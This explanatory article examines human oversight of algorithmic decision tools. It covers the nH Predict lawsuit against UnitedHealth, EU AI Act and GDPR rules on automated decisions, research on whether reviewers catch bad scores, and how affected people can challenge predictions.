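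Lee and colleagues asked whether readers of university applications are swayed by the particular score they see. They built two models that were about equally accurate at predicting admission to a selective US university. The models gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score readers saw. This avoided the ethical problem of planting errors, because neither score was known to be worse.

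Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The readers evidently didn't treat the score as an instruction. The experiment rules out a large influence but not a modest one, because the margin of error allows an effect of up to about 1.1 points. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect of that size would raise a typical applicant's chance of admission by roughly a quarter.

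It also can't show whether readers would have noticed a badly wrong score, because the result would have been the same whether they checked every score carefully or ignored them all.

### nH Predict and the authority to disagree

A lawsuit in Minnesota depends on whether an insurer's staff were allowed to disagree with a forecast. The forecast came from nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, has belonged to UnitedHealth Group since 2020. According to the complaint, as reported in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, the tool compares each patient with a database of 6 million others and predicts a discharge date.

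The plaintiffs, who sued in November 2023, are patients who had UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans, or those patients' families. These plans are private insurance that replaces the US government's standard cover for older people. In *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing in which each side summarises its case, the plaintiffs allege that the company made its nurses and doctors "adhere precisely" to the tool's output. The original complaint also alleged that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who did not follow the output.

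InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a separate report by the health news site STAT, which said internal documents showed a target for clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm predicted. If managers applied the target to each patient, a 20-day forecast would leave a margin of less than five hours and practically no room for judgment. If they applied it to the average of many patients, staff could extend one stay as long as they shortened another.

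UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum told Becker's that qualified physicians, "not AI", make the decisions about medical necessity (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). It describes nH Predict as a guide that helps carers plan patients' recovery. UnitedHealth Group again denied the central allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September.

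No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, leaving two about the insurance contract. The contract documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the remaining question is whether the company kept to that. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) of 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota expressly left the tool's role in coverage decisions for later.

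The March order gives the plaintiffs access to evidence that could settle whether staff were free to disagree with the forecast. UnitedHealth must hand over evaluation and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors going back to November 2017, before it started using nH Predict. If the company rewarded staff for matching the forecast, those records should show it. The court refused to order disclosure of the source code, which would reveal little about whether staff could disagree.

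A trial is at least a year away. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and set the trial-ready date at about 6 December 2027. These dates may have moved, because on 1 September 2026 she extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and told both sides to propose changes to the rest of the timetable (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

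Reports of the case often repeat the complaint's allegations that the tool has a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The complaint bases the error rate on how often the insurer's denials were reversed on review. If both figures are right, that rate comes from about 2 in every 1,000 denials and provides almost no evidence about the rest.

The other figure comes from a 2024 Senate report, which the court cites. The report found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This fits the allegation, but the company changed its contractor and its tool at the same time. Becker's reports in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% of those for inpatient rehabilitation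 facilities. naviHealth told the court in a declaration that it doesn't use nH Predict for either. If that is correct, naviHealth could deny requests at high rates without the tool.

### What the law requires of human oversight

US rules for Medicare Advantage require insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's individual circumstances, not on an algorithm's output alone. A physician or similar professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. European law specifies in more detail what the human reviewer must be able to do.

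Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Like the Act's logging and documentation duties, Article 14 will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

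The two articles cover information, competence and authority fairly well, but don't mention performance targets. A company could let its staff reverse a score and then lower their performance ratings for doing so. A regulator might argue that such staff lack real authority, but nobody has yet tested that argument.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Because of the word "solely", an organisation might escape the rule by adding an employee who approves whatever the computer suggests.

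The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no recourse, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency would deny having made a decision.

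After the SCHUFA ruling, whether a person is at the end of the process matters less than how far the score determines the result. The court gave no percentage for this, and one can't be worked out from override rates alone. If a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, its staff may be following the score, or they may have checked each case and agreed with it. Testing whether staff catch deliberately planted errors could help a court tell which.

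### Whether oversight rules make tools safer

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Most either banned fully automated decisions, required officials to keep their discretion, or required "meaningful" human involvement.

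He argues first that the evidence suggests people can't reliably do what the policies expect. They accept bad advice, reject good advice, and sometimes do so in ways that disadvantage particular groups. Second, he argues that requiring these people to oversee a flawed tool makes it look acceptable. The agency can buy the tool, cite the person overseeing it as a safeguard, and blame that person when something goes wrong, even though the agency and the supplier made the important choices.

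Green would require an agency to justify a tool before using it and to show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

The bail study supports Green's first step, since most judges made the results worse, but the child welfare study counts against it. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that organisations should let people contradict a tool and design systems that help them find mistakes. Together, the two studies suggest that oversight can work but that nobody should assume it does. That undermines a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but strengthens the case for requiring agencies to test their oversight first.

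Another reply is that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe others in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), such as giving reasons for a decision, treating those affected with dignity and taking legal responsibility. A parent accused of neglect may reasonably want to speak to someone who can listen, even if that person predicts no better than the software. This is a fair point, but a reviewer who can listen and explain without being able to change the result is providing something closer to customer service than to oversight.

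Removing the human wouldn't solve Green's problem, because a fully automated system would have acted on every one of Allegheny County's miscalculated scores. His proposal is easier to defend as an addition to Article 14 than as a replacement. The article requires developers to make effective oversight possible, but it doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors.

### How the affected person can challenge a prediction

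People often know best what is wrong with a prediction about them. Under the GDPR, people in the EU can ask for the data an organisation holds on them and have mistakes corrected. When an exception for contracts or consent allows a fully automated decision, they can also demand a human review, give their own view and contest the result.

People can't do much to challenge an automated decision without knowing how the data led to it. In Austria, a customer was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the company had actually used the data to reach the result. A mathematical formula wouldn't be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that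 this would expose a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

Correcting a fact is much easier than contesting a forecast. Suppose a loan applicant's credit file lists three missed payments that belong to someone else with the same name. The applicant can prove the mistake, have the entries removed, and ask the lender to decide again with a new score. But if all the data are right and the tool still predicts a 30% chance of default, the applicant can't prove they would have repaid the loan. They can only offer facts the model didn't have, such as a new job, to someone with the power to act on them.

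In US health insurance, the usual way to override a decision is to appeal it. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the health department's inspector general, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which are different from nH Predict's forecasts of how long a patient will stay. Becker's reports that patients or their representatives appealed 18% of denials and that insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7%.

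Appeals overturned about 17% of all denials. Nobody appealed another 82%, and, as with the detained defendants, nobody knows how many of those a second look would have changed. People may appeal mainly when their case is strong, or they may send documents that the first reviewer never saw. But they may also fail to appeal because they are ill, don't know that they can, or can't wait for an answer.

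Gene Lokken, the first plaintiff named in the nH Predict case, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth agrees that appeals were made on his behalf and that it did not cover his care after the denial. According to the complaint, he paid about $150,000 to stay in the nursing facility for another year, until his death.
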